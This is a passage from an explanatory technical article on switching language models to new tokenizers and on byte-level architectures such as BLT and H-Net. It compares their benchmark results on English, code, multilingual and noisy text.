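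After this training, the hypernetwork can produce embeddings for tokenizers it has never seen. Minixhofer and colleagues switched Mistral 7B to GPT-2's tokenizer for English tests and to the tokenizer of StarCoder, a code model, for programming tests. They also trained some versions on another 800 million tokens, including one that kept the original tokenizer.

| Version of Mistral 7B | English | Programming |
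|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Old tokenizer, further training | 76.8% | 26.7% |
| New tokenizer, no further training | 73.0% | 23.2% |
| New tokenizer, further training | 74.9% | 27.6% |

These losses are small for a complete change of vocabulary. An earlier method, which builds new embeddings as weighted averages of old ones, scored only 55.6% on English and 13.3% on programming before further training.

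StarCoder's tokenizer uses about 10% fewer tokens for code. After further training, the model transferred to that tokenizer beat the control by 0.9 points, and Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer may suit code better. The evidence is thin, because the difference ranged from −3.7 to +5.5 points across the five programming languages, and the transferred model was still slightly worse than the original.

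Results in other human languages were mixed. Minixhofer and colleagues gave Mistral a separate tokenizer for each language, without further training. On XCOPA, a test of common-sense reasoning, it needed less than half as many tokens in nine languages, and its average score rose from 54.6% to 57.1%, although in some languages it did little better than guessing. Its scores fell on a translated knowledge test. In German its score dropped from 51.6% to 43.7% with 37% fewer tokens, and in Russian it dropped from 49.9% to 35.1% with 47% fewer.

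Later methods use distillation, in which one model learns to match another's predictions. In *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025), the teacher is the model with its old tokenizer and the student is the same model with the new one. Their tokens differ, so the method compares the probabilities the two models give to the same stretch of text. For example, the old tokenizer might split "newest" into "new" and "est", to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. If "newest" is one token for the student, training pushes its probability towards 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

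This method moved Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen2's tokenizer with about 0.6 billion tokens of training, and the model's average score over seven benchmarks fell only slightly, from 59.3% to 58.6%. Gemma 2 2B's average fell from 58.0% to 55.1%. Moving the models to single bytes lowered scores further, to best averages of 53.5% for Llama and 51.3% for Gemma. With Qwen2's tokenizer, Llama's score on Chinese exam questions fell from 40.2% to 33.3%, even though the tokenizer comes from a Chinese company. The training data consisted mainly of English instructions, so the model probably had little chance to learn the new Chinese tokens.

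A related method in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) also recovered most of Llama's general knowledge after the same change of tokenizer, but did not fully preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. *Bolmo* (2025) reports better results for bytes. It converted existing models with about one and seven billion parameters into byte-level models that matched or beat the best token-based models of their size. Bolmo's architecture was designed for the conversion, whereas the distillation experiment mostly kept the original network.

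### Models that group bytes themselves

A model that reads bytes one at a time needs a vocabulary of only 256, but its input is about four times as long as it would be in tokens. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with token-based models that used a vocabulary of 49,152. The byte models predicted text better than token-based models with the same number of parameters, but always worse than those trained with the same amount of compute, even though the byte models used two extra techniques to help them learn. Running the token-based models' layers four times over closed most of the gap at equal size, so the byte models' advantage there seems to come largely from doing more computation on the same text.

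Other designs save computation by grouping bytes inside the model. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) describes a model (BLT) with three parts. A small network reads the bytes and combines each group, called a patch, into one vector. A large network processes the patches, and a second small network turns its output back into bytes. The large network does most of the computation, so longer, and therefore fewer, patches reduce the total.

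A separate byte-level model with 100 million parameters estimates the entropy of each next byte. In the simplest version, a new patch starts wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is hard to predict and forms a patch of its own. The "e" is also hard to predict, but everything after it is easy, so "eorge R.R. Martin" forms a single patch.

H-Net, introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns the boundaries between groups of bytes together with the rest of the model. It compares the internal vectors of neighbouring bytes and tends to start a new group where they differ. An extra term in the training loss keeps the model from making every byte its own group or putting too many bytes in one. H-Net can repeat the process to build groups of groups. It mostly learned to cut at spaces with one level of grouping, while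 with two it sometimes put a phrase like "such as" into one group.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Both teams trained a token-based model for comparison, using the same computing budget. BLT and its comparison model each have eight billion parameters and use the data and training budget of a one-trillion-token run. The H-Net results are for the two-level version, whose comparison model has 1.3 billion parameters. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Higher is better in every row except the two for BPB.

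| Model | Test | Token-based | Byte-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLT | HellaSwag, clean text | 79.1% | 80.6% |
| BLT | HellaSwag, noisy text | 56.9% | 64.3% |
| BLT | 27 languages into English, BLEU | 12.1 | 14.0 |
| BLT | English into 27 languages, BLEU | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| BLT | Python tasks (HumanEval) | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| H-Net | HellaSwag, clean text | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| H-Net | HellaSwag, noisy text | 32.3% | 40.9% |
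| H-Net | Chinese, BPB | 0.740 | 0.703 |
| H-Net | Program code, BPB | 0.338 | 0.316 |

The byte-based models score higher than the token-based model in every row, and their lead is larger on noisy text than on clean text. Much of H-Net's lead on noisy text comes from text with altered capitalization, which tokenizers split badly. On text entirely in capitals, H-Net scored 61.7% and the token-based model scored 43.0%. With letters missing, the scores were 34.7% and 30.7%. That lead is no larger than on clean text, although both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

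More training data can produce the same robustness. Llama 3.1 8B, a token-based model trained on 16 trillion tokens, matched BLT's score of 64.3% on noisy HellaSwag. But more data did not help on CUTE, which tests spelling and the editing of words and letters. BLT scored 54.1%, the token-based model trained on the same data 27.5%, and Llama 3.1 20.0%. Pagnoni and colleagues note that better prompts might help the token-based models. Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap on the same test between a byte model with one billion parameters (99.6%) and a token-based one (76.4%).

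In translation, BLT gained most in languages that Llama 3's tokenizer covers poorly. It scored 12.7 for Bengali into English, compared with 4.7 for the token-based model, and 7.4 for Georgian, compared with 1.7. But both models scored over 41 for German, so most of the gap between languages remained without a tokenizer. This suggests that the tokenizer was not the main obstacle for small languages, and the remaining gap is probably due to their small share of the training data. BLT was also worse than the token-based model at translating from English into Vietnamese (23.7 against 28.4) and Thai (7.7 against 10.5).

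*Scratchpad Patching* (2026) ranked several kinds of model by bits per byte (BPB) in 200 languages. A model that reads every byte separately had the best average rank and the token-based model ranked poorly, but ranks don't show how large the differences were.

The results for code may have more to do with how the models use their computation than with mismatch. H-Net's groups averaged 7.2 bytes of code, twice as many as a Llama 3 token, so its main network ran half as often and could have 28 layers, compared with 13 in the token-based model. A simpler version that always cuts at spaces and similar characters did as well as H-Net on code, with a BPB of 0.316. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, the simpler version was slightly worse than the token-based model, so H-Net's learned boundaries helped there. A tokenizer trained on Chinese would have been a harder test than Llama 3's.

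Dividing bytes into fixed-size groups works badly. On English text, a version of H-Net with groups of six bytes had a BPB of 0.780, compared with 0.756 for the token-based model and 0.743 for the two-level version with learned groups. Fixed group size may also explain why the byte-level model in Maliyawala and Lisal's experiment, which used groups of four, did worse than BPE, by the widest margin on code.

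### Unfamiliar text without a vocabulary

A byte-level model cannot have under-trained tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp", because it has no vocabulary entries for whole strings. But a string that was rare in training is still rare when the model reads it as bytes. This would explain why ByT5 lost about as much accuracy on altered questions as the average model in *TokSuite*.

BLT also brings back something like a vocabulary. To give each byte some context, it looks up the last three to eight bytes in additional embedding tables. A formula assigns each byte sequence to a row, and many sequences share a row because there are far fewer rows than possible sequences. An unusual string may therefore be assigned rows that were trained mostly on other strings, or hardly trained at all. Pagnoni and colleagues found these tables vital for matching token-based models, but did not test whether the tables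 cause errors on rare strings.

The rules for grouping bytes also depend on training data. BLT's small entropy model determines which text gets long patches, much as a tokenizer's training corpus determines which text gets long tokens. Training the small model on the same data as the main model avoids a mismatch between the two, but users can still enter text unlike that data. The small model should predict such text poorly and so produce many short patches, which means the text takes more compute to process, as it does when a tokenizer splits unfamiliar text into many tokens.

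Repetitive text causes the opposite problem. Pagnoni and colleagues found that patches grew longer in multiple-choice questions because repeated phrases become easy to predict. The large network therefore used less computation on them. For their largest model, they cleared the small model's context at every new line and started patches where entropy rose sharply, rather than where it exceeded a fixed threshold. After training, they also lowered the threshold for starting a patch, which improved scores but required more computation.

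H-Net can handle at least one kind of unfamiliar input, text with the spaces removed, which it often still separates into words. But the size of its groups also varies with the text. The two-level models had a target of nine bytes per group but averaged 7.2 on code and 5.8 on Chinese, even though each had been trained on the kind of text it was processing.
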